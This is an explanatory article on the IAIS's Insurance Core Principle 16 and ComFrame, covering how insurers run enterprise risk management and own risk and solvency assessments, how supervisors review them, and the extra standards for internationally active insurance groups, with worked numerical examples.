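# Insurance Core Principle 16 and ComFrame as a global standard for risk self-assessment

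## Why is there a global standard for how insurers assess their own risks?

Insurance Core Principle 16 is a global standard for how insurers manage and assess their own risks. The standard comes from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body of the public authorities, called supervisors, that oversee insurers. In countries that follow the principle, supervisors require every insurer to have an enterprise risk management (ERM) framework, which is the set of strategies, policies and processes it uses to handle all its risks together. They also require every insurer to carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which it regularly examines how well it manages risk and whether it can pay what it owes, both now and in the likely future.

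### How an insurer fails

An insurer collects premiums first and pays out later. Someone who buys an annuity, a policy that pays an income for life, may pay the premium at 50 and still be drawing the income at 85. A shop that sells below cost finds out within weeks, but an insurer that charges too little can carry on for years on cash from new customers before claims expose the mistake.

This can happen even when claims turn out as expected. Suppose safe investments earn 4% a year and an insurer promises to pay 100 in thirty years. It needs 30.8 today to keep that promise. A thirty-year bond would lock in the 4% return, but the longest bond on sale runs for ten years, so the insurer buys that. Ten years later, the money has grown to 45.6, as planned, but interest rates have dropped to 2%. The insurer now needs 67.3 to reach 100 in the remaining twenty years. It is almost 22 short, even though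 it has paid no claims and lost no money on investments. The IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, which contains the principles now in force, warns that long enough assets may not exist for annuities, whole-life policies and some liability insurance.

This insurer is no longer solvent. In a draft glossary, the IAIS (2019) defined solvency as financial soundness, including the ability to meet obligations to policyholders when they fall due. Capital protects an insurer's solvency. Broadly, it is what remains of the insurer's assets after subtracting its liabilities, meaning everything it owes or expects to owe. If this insurer had started with 10 more of its own money and invested it in the same bond, it would have had an extra 14.8 by year ten, which is still too little. Supervisors therefore set a minimum, the regulatory capital requirement, and intervene when an insurer's capital falls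 below it.

### What a capital formula leaves out

Regulators usually calculate the capital requirement with a formula. For example, the Insurance Capital Standard, which the IAIS (2024) adopted for the largest cross-border groups, has charges for insurance, market, credit and operational risks, and combines them using tables of assumed correlations. Under the usual square-root rule, a charge of 60 for catastrophes and one of 80 for financial markets combine to 100 if the two risks are unrelated, and to 140 if they always occur together. Whoever writes the formula must choose a correlation in advance, but the IAIS singles out catastrophes and markets as showing little connection in ordinary times and possibly more in a crisis.

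Capital rules also typically cover a shorter period than a firm's business plan, for which the IAIS gives three to five years as an example. An insurer about to launch a product with a generous guarantee may look healthy under the formula because the risk comes from policies it has not yet sold. Even a five-year plan would end before year ten in the example above, so an insurer also needs a policy for managing the mismatch between its assets and its liabilities. Some other risks, such as damage to a firm's reputation, cannot be measured at all, and others have so few precedents that there is hardly any data to put into a formula.

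Capital also has to be available where and when the insurer needs it. An insurance group may have plenty in total but be unable to move it out of the subsidiary that holds it. After heavy losses, an insurer may be able to raise new capital only on bad terms, or not at all, because the same crisis has hit everyone else.

These are reasons to ask the firm to assess its own risks. It knows its contracts, its plans and the links between its subsidiaries far better than a supervisor can. It can also calculate its own economic capital, the amount it thinks it needs for its particular risks, and explain why that differs from the regulatory figure. California recently applied this idea to some newer threats. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reported in November that insurers there will have to assess how climate change, artificial intelligence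 and cyberattacks could affect their finances.

An insurer that assesses its own risks has reasons to understate them. Capital is expensive, and a manager whose bonus depends on growth will not look for reasons to stop growing. The IAIS's *Guidance paper on enterprise risk management for capital adequacy and solvency purposes* (2007) warns about risk reports that reach the board late, filtered or too optimistic. The IAIS has kept the formula-based capital requirement, added the self-assessment (ORSA) as a supplement, and has the supervisor review the result. The supervisor may also set its own stress tests, in which insurers work out how a given shock would affect them. Much therefore depends on how closely the supervisor examines the ORSA.

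### A voluntary body and its rules

A country could require an ORSA on its own, but part of the reason for a global standard is that insurance groups cross borders. Trouble in one company can drain money from its sister companies abroad, so supervisors have a stake in how well their counterparts in other countries do the job. The IAIS also gives financial stability as an aim, alongside protecting policyholders. A shared text gives outsiders a benchmark for assessing each country.

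Insurance supervisors founded the IAIS in 1994, and its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, which account for 97% of the world's insurance premiums according to the IAIS's *Year in Review 2025* (2026). A jurisdiction can be smaller than a country; individual US states, for example, have their own insurance departments. Membership is voluntary and the IAIS cannot pass laws. It publishes 24 Insurance Core Principles (ICPs), on subjects from governance to the treatment of customers, and encourages its members to put them into practice.

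Each principle has three layers, which differ in what they require of a country. The top layer is the principle statement, a sentence or so on what must be in place. The second is the standards, which are the requirements against which assessors judge a country; Principle 16 has sixteen. The third is guidance, which the IAIS provides to help readers understand and apply the other two. Guidance contains no requirements, and assessors do not grade countries on it. In guidance, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" a suggestion.

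For example, one standard requires an insurer to analyse, in its ORSA, its ability to stay in business over a longer period than capital rules typically cover, but only the guidance specifies three to five years. A country whose insurers look ahead two and a half years would depart from the guidance but could still argue that it meets the standard.

Principle 16 binds supervisors rather than insurers. Almost every standard in it opens with the words "The supervisor requires", followed by what the supervisor must demand of the insurer. An insurer therefore cannot break Principle 16 itself, but it can break the national law or rule that puts the principle into effect. If there is no such rule, the failing is the country's. For most standards, a country must have both legislation and supervisory practice to count as observing them.

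How much a supervisor should demand depends on proportionality, which underlies all the ICPs. The IAIS uses the term to mean that a country may implement the principles in a way that suits its laws, markets and consumers, and that a supervisor may be stricter or more lenient with an insurer depending on the risks it runs and the harm its failure would do. The methods may vary as long as they achieve the same outcomes. A small insurer with simple one-year policies might test itself against a handful of bad scenarios, while a large life insurer would run thousands of simulations.

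Even with proportionality, every insurer should carry out an ORSA, whatever its size or complexity, a position the IAIS already held in 2007. It added in a footnote that a small firm may be less diversified and more exposed to outside shocks. Because proportionality allows flexibility, however, two countries can both claim to follow the principle and ask very different things of their insurers.

### From guidance paper to principle

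The idea of the ORSA predates the global financial crisis of 2008. The IAIS approved its guidance paper on 19 October 2007. The paper listed eight "key features" of good risk management, and the fifth was a regular ORSA covering the adequacy of the insurer's risk management and its "current, and likely future, solvency position". Today's standard uses almost the same words. The paper also included the three-to-five-year horizon and the distinction between economic and regulatory capital.

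The 2007 paper was not legally binding. Most of its key features set out what an insurer "should" do, and supervisors were only expected to encourage insurers to follow them. The IAIS called the paper an interim stage on the way to proper standards and wrote that some markets might not be able to follow all of it soon. The paper also treated the insurer as a single company and left group supervision to other work.

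On 1 October 2011, the IAIS adopted a new set of ICPs. (It now describes this as the first adoption of the ICPs, although its 2007 paper cites a set from 2003.) Risk management for solvency became Principle 16, which was now addressed to supervisors. Under the IAIS's *ICP 16 Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes*, the supervisor must establish requirements. That made it possible to hold a country to those requirements. The 2011 text also had guidance on groups, including the danger that losses in one company draw money out of the others. But the IAIS kept its old caveat that none of its members had to apply any specific part of the principle.

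In November 2019 the IAIS finished what it later called a comprehensive update. Intelligent Insurer (2019), a trade magazine, reported that the principles had been extensively reviewed and that the IAIS had adopted ComFrame, a set of additional standards for the largest cross-border groups. The IAIS's *Draft revisions to supervisory material related to the Holistic Framework* (2024) reprints the standards of Principle 16 as they stood after that update. The principle statement now explicitly required an ERM framework, while the 2011 version had mentioned only requirements that make insurers address their risks. Insurers had to identify how their risks depend on one another. Where necessary, supervisors also had to require stress tests against economy-wide shocks, closer management of liquidity (the ability to turn assets into cash in time) and some advance thought about how to recover from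 a crisis. These last additions were meant to do more than protect one firm's customers, as they are part of the Holistic Framework, the IAIS's programme against systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble among insurers spreads through the financial system.

The current text dates from 5 December 2024, when IAIS members met in Cape Town. The IAIS described the revision as targeted. The most substantial change to Principle 16 concerns recovery. Supervisors previously had to require insurers to evaluate their recovery options "as necessary". They must now require this of insurers generally, and require a full recovery plan from any insurer that is systemically important or whose failure would be critical. The announcement gave climate risk a lot of attention, but the climate additions to Principle 16 are in the guidance. Supervisors are not assessed directly on whether they follow that guidance,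 but they must still require insurers to identify all reasonably foreseeable material risks, which could well include climate risk.

Since then the IAIS has turned from writing standards to getting its members to apply them. In late October 2026 its online edition still gave December 2024 as the date of the latest revision. New rules on reporting and public disclosure for the largest cross-border groups were due for adoption in November 2026, according to the IAIS's *Newsletter December 2025 January 2026* (2026). These rules fall under Principles 9 and 20 and do not change Principle 16. The IAIS has also finished two revised papers on recovery and on resolution (the orderly winding-up or rescue of a failed insurer), but they are supporting material and add no requirements.

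### Who checks whom

Together, the rules form three levels of assessment. First, the insurer assesses itself, and its board and senior management are responsible for the ORSA. The supervisor then reviews the ORSA and the rest of the ERM framework, and requires the insurer to strengthen them where they fall short. Finally, outside bodies assess the supervisor. The best known are the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose Financial Sector Assessment Program includes reviews of how far a country observes the ICPs, on a scale from "observed" to "not observed". A supervisor can also assess itself and invite other supervisors to review the result.

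An IMF assessor evaluates the supervisor and does not redo an insurer's ORSA. The assessor reads laws and internal procedures and talks to officials and firms to judge whether the supervisor has the powers and staff to do its reviews and actually does them. An assessment can reveal that a supervisor never does its reviews, but if one insurer has misjudged its interest rate risk, only its own supervisor is likely to catch the mistake.

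A supervisor has the legal power to compel an insurer, but nobody can make a country act on a poor grade, and the IAIS accepts that some assessments will never become public. Pressure on countries has to come from reputation, other supervisors, or a government's own wish to improve.

People ask whether governments could oversee frontier AI in the same way, because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models also know their systems better than any public authority does, and nobody has a formula that captures the risks.

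## What does Insurance Core Principle 16 require?

The sixteen standards in Principle 16 follow roughly the order an insurer would do the work. Standards 16.1 to 16.9 concern the ERM framework, which covers how the insurer finds and measures its risks, how much risk it accepts, and which policies it follows. Standards 16.10 to 16.14 concern the ORSA, 16.15 covers recovery from a crisis, and 16.16 covers the supervisor's review. National rules turn these standards into duties for insurers, but much of the practical detail is in the IAIS's guidance, which is only a recommendation.

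### Finding and measuring risks

Standard 16.1 requires an insurer to identify all reasonably foreseeable material risks and how they depend on one another. The IAIS guidance lists six as a minimum: insurance risk (claims cost more than expected), market risk (prices or interest rates move against the insurer), credit risk (someone who owes the insurer money does not pay), concentration risk (the insurer is too exposed to one region, customer or investment), operational risk (people, systems or processes fail) and liquidity risk (cash runs short). It adds that others may matter, such as legal, political, reputational and climate-related risk. Standard 16.12 makes the six listed risks compulsory by requiring the ORSA to cover them.

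The distinction affects how the IAIS checks on its members. The IAIS's *PRP Questionnaire* (2024) is a set of mostly multiple-choice questions for supervisors in a peer review. For each of the six risks, the supervisor must state whether insurers have to consider it by law, under guidelines without legal force, only case by case, or not at all. Similar questions about group, climate and cyber risk are optional and do not affect the grade, because the IAIS treats these risks as matters of guidance.

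Dependencies between risks are harder to spot than single risks. Suppose an insurer covers homes in a coastal city and also owns bonds issued by the city's main bank. A hurricane would both cause claims and weaken the bank, yet the property team and the investment team may each think its exposure is modest. In an insurance group, loans, guarantees and outsourcing contracts also tie the companies together. The IAIS recommends that a group look at all of these links, including those with companies that do not sell insurance.

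Standard 16.2 requires the insurer to measure its risks with a sufficiently wide range of techniques. It needs several because some risks have far more data than others. A motor insurer can estimate next year's claims from thousands of past ones, but a major earthquake may hit its region once in a century, so it needs a model of faults and buildings to estimate those losses. Besides stress tests, insurers can use scenario analysis, which considers a combination of circumstances and which the IAIS suggests for climate change. A reverse stress test starts from the insurer's failure and works back to what could cause it. Where a risk cannot be sensibly quantified, as with damage to a reputation, the IAIS recommends a written assessment detailed enough to help manage the risk and a review of the controls meant to prevent it.

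Insurers may also build their own models, and the IAIS wants supervisors to encourage this where appropriate. It recommends that people other than a model's builders validate it, and that the board understand its limitations. The model in the ORSA should be consistent with the ones the insurer uses to set limits and run the business. Otherwise an insurer could show its supervisor one model and make decisions using a different one.

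The last test in 16.2 is whether the insurer's whole balance sheet would withstand a shock to the economy. The supervisor requires it "as necessary", so only some insurers have to run it. The IAIS is worried about products that could do damage in a crisis, such as savings policies with guaranteed returns that the insurer has not matched with suitable assets, and products that make the insurer sell assets automatically when prices fall. If many insurers sold at once, they would push prices down further.

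Four of the sixteen standards (16.2, 16.6, 16.9 and 16.12) include the words "as necessary", which let the supervisor decide which insurers must do the extra work. In its peer review, the IAIS asks whether the supervisor has a documented process for choosing which insurers must run the economy-wide test or decides case by case.

### Deciding how much risk to take

Standard 16.4 requires every insurer to have a statement of its risk appetite, which is the total amount and types of risk it is willing to take to reach its goals. The appetite must stay within the insurer's capacity, which is the risk it could bear given its capital, cash and circumstances. The insurer must also translate the statement into more detailed limits that staff follow in their daily work.

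For example, a board might decide that capital should never fall below 140% of the regulatory requirement. An underwriter in a branch office cannot apply that figure to her own decisions. She needs a limit such as no more than 20 million of insured buildings on one street, and the investment team needs one such as no more than 3% of assets in one bank. The board's statement has no effect unless someone has checked that the limits together keep the insurer above 140%.

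Each insurer decides how much risk is too much, because no standard sets that level. The supervisor judges whether the insurer's choice makes sense and whether the insurer acts on it. The IAIS suggests that supervisors read strategy papers and board reports alongside the risk appetite statement, and ask directors how the risk appetite has affected their decisions. If directors cannot name one such decision, the board has probably approved the statement without using it.

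Standard 16.3 requires the ERM framework to reflect how the insurer's risk appetite, risk limits, regulatory capital requirement, economic capital and risk monitoring relate to one another. If an insurer decides to sell more policies with guarantees, for example, it needs more capital and must obtain it, cut risk elsewhere or accept a smaller capital buffer. The IAIS recommends regular reports to the board so that directors notice when this happens. It also recommends comparing an internal model's past forecasts with what occurred.

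The framework should also cover reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Reinsurance can lower an insurer's capital requirement, but some contracts pass on much less risk than others. The IAIS therefore wants insurers to explicitly address less traditional kinds of reinsurance.

### Policies for running the business

Standards 16.5 to 16.8 each require the insurer to set out how it handles one area of its business. Standard 16.5 covers asset-liability management, which means making sure that money comes in from investments when the insurer needs to pay it out. The insurer must have an explicit policy for this that also explains how it relates to product design, pricing and investment. These links matter because mismatches often happen when departments do not talk to each other. For example, product designers might offer a thirty-year guarantee without knowing that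 the investment team cannot buy bonds that last that long.

The IAIS lets insurers run a mismatch between assets and liabilities if they manage it, for instance by holding capital against it. They may match each line of business separately or manage all lines together. Managing them together offers more chances for profit and for risks to offset each other, but it does not work where the law reserves certain assets for certain policyholders.

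Under 16.6, an insurer's investment policy must keep investment risk within the insurer's appetite and limits and explain how the insurer complies with the investment rules. It must also set explicit procedures for complex or opaque assets and for lightly regulated markets. Where necessary, it must state how much default risk the insurer will accept from counterparties, such as banks that owe it money. In its guidance, the IAIS advises insurers to consider banning or restricting derivatives if, for example, they cannot reliably measure potential losses or get an independent price. It also recommends that insurers consider how their investments and the climate affect each other.

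Underwriting is deciding which risks to insure and on what terms. 16.7 requires an underwriting policy that covers the kinds of risk the insurer will take on, any important links between those risks and the economy, and how underwriting fits with pricing and reinsurance. For an insurer that covers lenders against unpaid mortgages, for example, a recession would increase claims while reducing the value of its investments. The IAIS recommends that the policy name the products the insurer is willing to sell and set exposure limits. Insurers should also make sure that risks they have passed to a reinsurer will not return to them in adverse conditions.

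Every insurer must also have policies and processes for liquidity, so that it can pay what it owes in normal and bad times (16.8). An insurer can be solvent and still run out of cash. For example, if it has invested customers' savings in office buildings and many customers withdraw their money at short notice, it would have to sell buildings in a hurry.

Where the supervisor considers it necessary, 16.9 also requires an insurer to run liquidity stress tests, hold assets that it can sell quickly and has not pledged to anyone else, plan how to raise cash in an emergency, and submit a report to the supervisor. The IAIS intends these requirements for insurers that could face sudden demands for cash, for example because they use a lot of derivatives and must post collateral when prices move.

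### The ORSA, step by step

The ORSA overlaps with much of this. Respondents to a consultation on the 2019 revision said they could not see how the general requirements in 16.2 related to the ORSA requirements in 16.12. The IAIS replied in *Main public consultation comments received and resolution to holistic framework supervisory material* (2019) that 16.2 deals with ERM in general, whereas the ORSA also goes to the supervisor, and that insurers could reuse their existing processes where these applied.

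Standard 16.10 requires the ORSA. The next four standards specify who is responsible for it, which risks it covers and how it treats capital, and require it to cover a longer period than the capital rules do. The rest of the procedure is set out in guidance.

The board and senior management must be responsible for the ORSA (16.11), even if the insurer hires consultants to do the calculations. The IAIS recommends that the board set and approve a rigorous process and oversee how management carries it out.

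The insurer starts by listing its material risks (16.12). The list must include the six named earlier and, if the insurer belongs to a group, the risks that come from the group. Where the supervisor considers it necessary, the insurer must also test itself against severe but plausible economic shocks and against trouble at the firms that owe it money. The IAIS recommends judging each risk together with its controls, since a large, well-controlled risk may be less dangerous than a smaller, unmonitored one.

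The insurer should then state which of these risks it can quantify and which it cannot. This prevents the common error of adding up only the measurable risks, which in effect counts all the others as zero. A director who sees only the total may not realise what is missing.

The insurer must work out the overall financial resources it needs, given its risk appetite and business plans (16.13). It must consider the quality of its capital as well as the amount. Money from ordinary shareholders can absorb losses while the insurer is still trading, whereas subordinated debt mostly protects policyholders once the insurer has failed, because the insurer repays it only after paying them. The insurer must also take the ORSA into account when it decides what to do about its risks.

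The insurer must then carry out what the IAIS calls a continuity analysis (16.14). It must project its financial position over that longer horizon (three to five years, in the IAIS's example) and test whether it could still meet its capital requirement. The projection should include policies the insurer has not yet sold and the premiums it expects to charge for them, and should cover a range of bad outcomes. If the insurer assumes it would respond to trouble by cutting dividends, for example, someone sufficiently senior should have approved that assumption.

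ICP 16 also recommends that insurers add a reverse stress test to these projections. The insurer identifies what would probably put it out of business, including a loss of market confidence as well as financial losses, and what it could do to prevent that. The IAIS accepts that this analysis may be mostly qualitative. ComFrame requires the test for the largest international groups.

The insurer should write down the ORSA's main results, reasoning, calculations and action plans. It must repeat the ORSA "regularly", but the standard sets no interval. The Institute of International Finance and the Geneva Association, two industry bodies, noted in the IAIS's *Public consultation comments on draft revised ICPs 8, 15, 16* (2018) that many insurers already had to do an ORSA every year under local rules. The IAIS also recommends a new ORSA whenever the insurer's risks change significantly, as they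 might if it bought a competitor or began selling a new kind of policy.

Independent validation is also recommended rather than required. The IAIS recommends that, "where appropriate", a suitably experienced person from inside or outside the firm should review the ORSA as a whole. A country can therefore meet the standards even if nobody independent checks an ORSA before it reaches the supervisor.

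### An invented example

A hypothetical insurer has capital of 500 and a regulatory requirement of 300, a ratio of 167%. It estimates that it needs 340, more than the requirement, because it insures many homes along one stretch of coast and the standard formula does not fully capture this risk. Its risk appetite sets a floor of 140% of the requirement, which is 420 today. The insurer's capital is comfortably above all three amounts.

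The insurer plans to grow, and by year three the extra business will raise its capital requirement to 330. It pays out its profits as dividends, so its capital stays at 500. In the ORSA it tests a year in which a severe storm and a fall in share prices together cost it 120. In response, it considers buying more reinsurance, which would cut the requirement to 290, and withholding a dividend, which would add 30 to its capital.

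| Invented insurer | Capital | Requirement | Ratio | Capital needed for the 140% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 | 300 | 167% | 420 |
| Year three, as planned | 500 | 330 | 152% | 462 |
| Year three, after the stress | 380 | 330 | 115% | 462 |
| With more reinsurance | 380 | 290 | 131% | 406 |
| With the dividend withheld as well | 410 | 290 | 141% | 406 |

The board learns that today's 167% ratio is a poor guide to year three, because growth alone cuts the insurer's cushion above its floor from 80 to 38, even without stress. Giving up growth would not solve the problem. With the requirement still at 300, the same stress would leave a ratio of 127%, or 137% with the dividend withheld. Both are below the floor, so the insurer needs the reinsurance to get back above it.

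The board also learns that the plan leaves a margin of only 4, because the insurer ends up with 410 and needs 406. If the stress cost 125 instead of 120, or if the reinsurance cost 5, which the example ignores, the ratio would fall back below 140%. The directors could buy the reinsurance now, pay smaller dividends or grow more slowly. They could also lower the floor to 110%, but that would remove the problem only on paper, and a supervisor should want to know why they had done it.

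A reverse stress test of the same business starts with a breach of the capital requirement and looks for events that could cause it. In year three, a loss of 170 would reduce capital to the required 330 if the insurer did nothing, and any further loss would put it in breach. The board can then ask what might cause a loss of that size. Two storms in one season might, or one storm followed by the failure of a reinsurer.

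The supervisor can see from the same figures that the insurer would still meet its legal requirement after the stress, even if it took no action. But the recovery depends on buying reinsurance just after a disaster, when prices may have jumped. With the dividend measure alone, the ratio would reach only 124%. The supervisor might ask the insurer to repeat the calculation without the reinsurance, or to show that a reinsurer has already agreed to sell it.

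The supervisor also sees other insurers' ORSAs, so it can spot risks that an insurer's board can't see from its own figures. For example, if ten insurers on the same coast all plan to buy reinsurance after the same storm, some of them may not get it.

### Recovery from a crisis

The insurer in the example is weakened but still sound. Standard 16.15 deals with situations that threaten an insurer's survival. Every insurer must consider in advance which risks could put it in that position and what it could do to recover. Some must also have a full recovery plan, written while business is normal so that they don't have to come up with options during a crisis.

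Supervisors must regularly assess which insurers need a plan, using established criteria. The IAIS suggests looking at an insurer's size, the complexity of its structure, its connections with other firms, and how easily others could take over its services. Supervisors may also require plans from enough insurers to cover a minimum share of the market. They should check whether a plan is credible and have the insurer correct any serious weaknesses. An insurer in severe trouble should act whether or not it has a plan, and one with a plan may have to depart from it if events differ from those it planned for.

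This could be a heavy burden for a small firm. To allow for this, the IAIS added guidance after the consultation clarifying that supervisors may apply the duty differently to different insurers, according to its *Public consultation on draft revisions to supervisory material* (2024). Small insurers in particular can use their ORSA as the basis for thinking about recovery. The invented insurer has already done some of this work by listing its two responses and working out how much each would help.

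### What the supervisor does with the ORSA

Standard 16.16 requires the supervisor to review the insurer's ERM framework, including the ORSA. The standard sets no pass mark, but where necessary the supervisor must require the insurer to strengthen the framework, its solvency assessment or its capital management.

The IAIS describes in its guidance what a review might involve. The supervisor should regularly receive the ORSA report and see the important stress test results and the main assumptions behind them. It should ask who is responsible for what and whether the insurer is within its stated risk appetite. It should also be able to order further calculations.

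The supervisor may design its own test and have several insurers run it. Insurers choose their own ORSA scenarios, so one may test a mild recession and another a severe one, which makes their results hard to compare. A common test removes that difference. It can also show how a single event, such as a pandemic, would affect many insurers at once.

If the supervisor finds the insurer's risk management or solvency assessment inadequate, it should take appropriate measures, such as asking for more frequent reports, demanding better controls or requiring more capital. The IAIS recommends extra capital only in appropriate circumstances and under a transparent framework, because routine additions would undermine the standard capital rules. Insurers would also soon stop admitting weaknesses in their ORSAs if every admission led to a higher capital requirement.

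The supervisor can also intervene when capital falls below the levels it sets under Principle 17. In the example, the insurer's ratio is 167% today and would fall to 115% under the stress, so it would not breach a trigger set at 100% in either case. The ORSA gives the supervisor a reason to talk to the insurer years earlier than a breach would. But that conversation depends much more on the supervisor's judgement and persistence than a response to a breached numerical limit would.

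Principle 16 does not require anyone to publish an ORSA. The IAIS notes in guidance that publishing information on risk management may improve transparency and make insurers easier to compare, but it leaves the decision to supervisors and tells them to consider that some of the information is commercially sensitive. During the IAIS consultation, the American insurer Prudential Financial opposed any further public disclosure on these subjects. Secrecy probably makes insurers more candid with their supervisors, but it also means that policyholders and researchers usually cannot tell whether a supervisor has missed something.

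### Is it too much for a small insurer?

The industry's main complaint is about the amount of detail. In the same IAIS consultation, Insurance Europe, which represents European insurers, argued that much of the guidance was too granular, including the material on asset-liability management, investment, underwriting and the ORSA. It wrote that many of the requirements might suit a complex insurer with long-term business, but not a small or medium-sized one with simple assets and no long-term policies. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations made the same point in almost the same words.

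These trade bodies have an interest in lighter rules, but others also objected. The International Actuarial Association, which welcomed the revision overall, called the principle too long and thought that parts of it reflected only the life insurer's view. It objected, for instance, to the idea that liquidity is always a material risk, which is not true of every insurer that covers cars or buildings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance supervisors, supported most of the new introductory guidance, but thought supervisors should promote ERM, and possibly require it of insurers above a certain size. The Cincinnati Insurance Company wanted the IAIS to scrap the principle altogether.

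In response to a complaint that ComFrame was too prescriptive, the IAIS wrote in its *Summary of main consultation comments on ComFrame in ICPs 8, 15, 16* (2018) that the ICPs are minimum requirements and that it expects countries to implement and apply them proportionately. It repeated the argument about proportionality in its *Summary of main comments received during the 2018 public consultation* (2019). The IAIS did not consider comments that some respondents to the later consultation made on the ICPs themselves, because only ComFrame was open for discussion.

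In principle this is a good answer, because the objection is to guidance, and guidance contains no requirements. The current guidance is also flexible in places. Insurance Europe had argued that nobody should dictate the format of a risk appetite statement, and the IAIS now accepts that an insurer might not set out its risk appetite in a single document.

The peer review questionnaire makes the answer less convincing. One scored question is whether supervisors require insurers to consider eight factors in their asset-liability policy. Two of these, whether to reserve some assets for particular policyholders and how to manage very long liabilities, appear in the guidance but not in the standard. The top answer on measuring risk describes a wide range of techniques and gives reverse stress testing as an example, which also comes from the guidance. Another question is whether the supervisor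 requires a wide range of techniques from all insurers or only "sometimes, but not always". A supervisor that spares small firms would have to choose the second answer, although it could explain why in a comment box, which the IAIS promises to take into account. A supervisor that wants a good grade therefore has some reason to require all of this from every insurer.

The complaint is thus more convincing as a warning about how supervisors and reviewers use the guidance than as a criticism of the standards. For example, an insurer that covers farm buildings in one province under one-year policies has little need for a long paper on matching assets to liabilities, and its supervisor could accept a page. But one storm could hit most of its customers, so it has more reason than a large, diversified insurer to work out what that storm would cost and whether its reinsurance would pay.

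## What more must internationally active insurance groups do under ComFrame?

ComFrame sets additional standards for the largest cross-border insurance groups, which the IAIS calls internationally active insurance groups (IAIGs). Twenty-four of these standards, numbered with the prefix CF, belong to Principle 16 and apply on top of the sixteen that cover every insurer. Some require IAIGs to do things that other insurers do only if their supervisor asks or if they choose to follow the guidance. Others deal with problems specific to groups, such as money that one subsidiary owes another.

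### Which groups count

Under standard CF 23.0.a, a group is an internationally active insurance group if it meets criteria for both international activity and size. It meets the activity criterion if it sells insurance in at least three jurisdictions and earns at least 10% of its gross written premiums outside its home jurisdiction. Gross written premiums are the premiums on the policies it sells, before it pays for reinsurance. It meets the size criterion if its three-year average is at least $50 billion in total assets or $10 billion in gross written premiums.

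Suppose a group has assets of $70 billion and premiums of $8 billion, and earns $1 billion of those premiums in two foreign countries. Its assets are large enough and 12.5% of its premiums are foreign, so it is an IAIG. If its foreign premiums were $0.7 billion, or 8.75% of the total, it would not qualify, whatever its size.

The IAIS counts the United States as one jurisdiction and each member state of the European Union as a separate one when deciding whether an insurer is internationally active. An American insurer can therefore sell in all fifty states without being internationally active, while a Belgian insurer could qualify by selling enough in France and Luxembourg.

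Supervisors may depart from the tests in limited circumstances, for documented and verifiable reasons. A supervisor might include a group that is about to cross the thresholds through a merger, or one that has split up its business to stay below them. It might also include a group at a foreign supervisor's request, if the group's business is important in that supervisor's country. It might leave out a group that is about to sell its foreign business, or one whose foreign premiums together exceed 10% of its total premiums but are negligible in each country. The IAIS recommends that supervisors review these decisions at least every three years.

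The IAIS's *Register of IAIGs*, which relies on what supervisors disclose, listed 61 groups from 19 jurisdictions on 14 October 2026. Thirteen were American, seven French, seven Japanese and five British. Mainland China had one, the reinsurer China Re.

### Who answers for the group

Each IAIG has a group-wide supervisor, which oversees the group as a whole. For MetLife this is New York's Department of Financial Services, and for Zurich Insurance Group it is the Swiss regulator, FINMA. Other supervisors remain responsible for the group's insurers in their own countries, but they are supposed to consider how their actions affect the rest of the group. A group's supervisors can meet in a supervisory college to share information and coordinate.

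Some group-wide supervisors have legal power over the parent company. Others have power only over the group's insurers, and must use it to deal with risks that come from elsewhere in the group. The IAIS mostly accepts either approach if it achieves the same outcome.

A group is not a legal entity, so the supervisor must address its demands to a particular company. ComFrame calls this company the Head of the IAIG. It controls all the insurers in the group and any other companies that pose a risk to them. If more than one company fits, the supervisor picks the one with the most control. To decide, the supervisor looks at who owns the shares and who in practice appoints directors, sets dividends and decides risk policy.

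The Head may be a holding company in the middle of the group rather than the ultimate parent. It should not be a bank if a banking supervisor oversees the bank and can supply the information the insurance supervisor needs. For example, the register lists BNP Paribas Cardif rather than the French bank that owns it.

Under most ComFrame standards in Principle 16, the group-wide supervisor must require something of the Head of the group. If a risk builds up between two subsidiaries, neither can blame the other for missing it, because the Head is responsible for both.

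### From "as necessary" to always

For IAIGs, ComFrame removes the condition "as necessary" from all four base standards that contain it. It also makes several recommendations compulsory.

| Subject | Other insurers | IAIGs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole balance sheet against economic shocks | "As necessary" (16.2) | Required (CF 16.2.b) |
| Stating how much default risk to accept from counterparties | "As necessary" (16.6) | Required (CF 16.6.b) |
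| Liquidity stress tests, liquid assets, funding plan and report | "As necessary" (16.9) | Required, with a report at least once a year (CF 16.9.a to d) |
| Testing for economic shocks and failing counterparties in the ORSA | "As necessary" (16.12) | Required (CF 16.12.b) |
| Reverse stress tests | Recommended | Required (CF 16.2.b) |
| Economic capital model | Generally optional | Required (CF 16.2.a) |
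| Independent review | Recommended for the ORSA, "where appropriate" | Required for the whole ERM framework at least every three years (CF 16.2.c) |
| Allowing for capital that cannot move within the group | Recommended for groups | Required in the group-wide ORSA (CF 16.12.a) |
| Full recovery plan | Required of some insurers (16.15) | Required (CF 16.15.a) |

The economic capital model is probably the most laborious of these requirements. An IAIG must have a model that covers every material risk it can foresee and quantify, in all the countries and sectors where it operates. The model estimates how much capital the group would need in bad but foreseeable situations. The group must consider this estimate in its ORSA alongside its regulatory capital requirement.

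The IAIS also recommends that an IAIG's scenarios cover the price and availability of reinsurance after a catastrophe, both of which the invented coastal insurer overlooked.

These requirements specify what an IAIG must do much more firmly than how well it must do it. The group chooses the stress tests it "deems relevant to its risk profile". The independent reviewer may be an employee who is not responsible for the part under review and has not been actively involved in it. Supervisors may vary the detail and frequency of liquidity tests and recovery plans between groups. An IAIG could therefore comply using weak scenarios and a friendly reviewer unless its supervisor looked closely at both.

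### Running the group as one business

An IAIG's ERM framework must be as consistent as possible across its companies (CF 16.1.a). Where it differs materially, the group must be open about the difference and link it to local law or to the risks of the local business. The framework must manage eight kinds of risk across borders: the six that every ORSA has to cover, plus group risk and strategic risk (CF 16.1.b).

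The group must also track important transactions between its own companies, and the risks and limits that go with them (CF 16.1.c). Consolidated accounts can omit these transactions. If one subsidiary lends 50 to another, the lender's asset and the borrower's debt cancel out in the combined accounts. But if the borrower fails, the lender may lose the 50 and have trouble paying its own customers.

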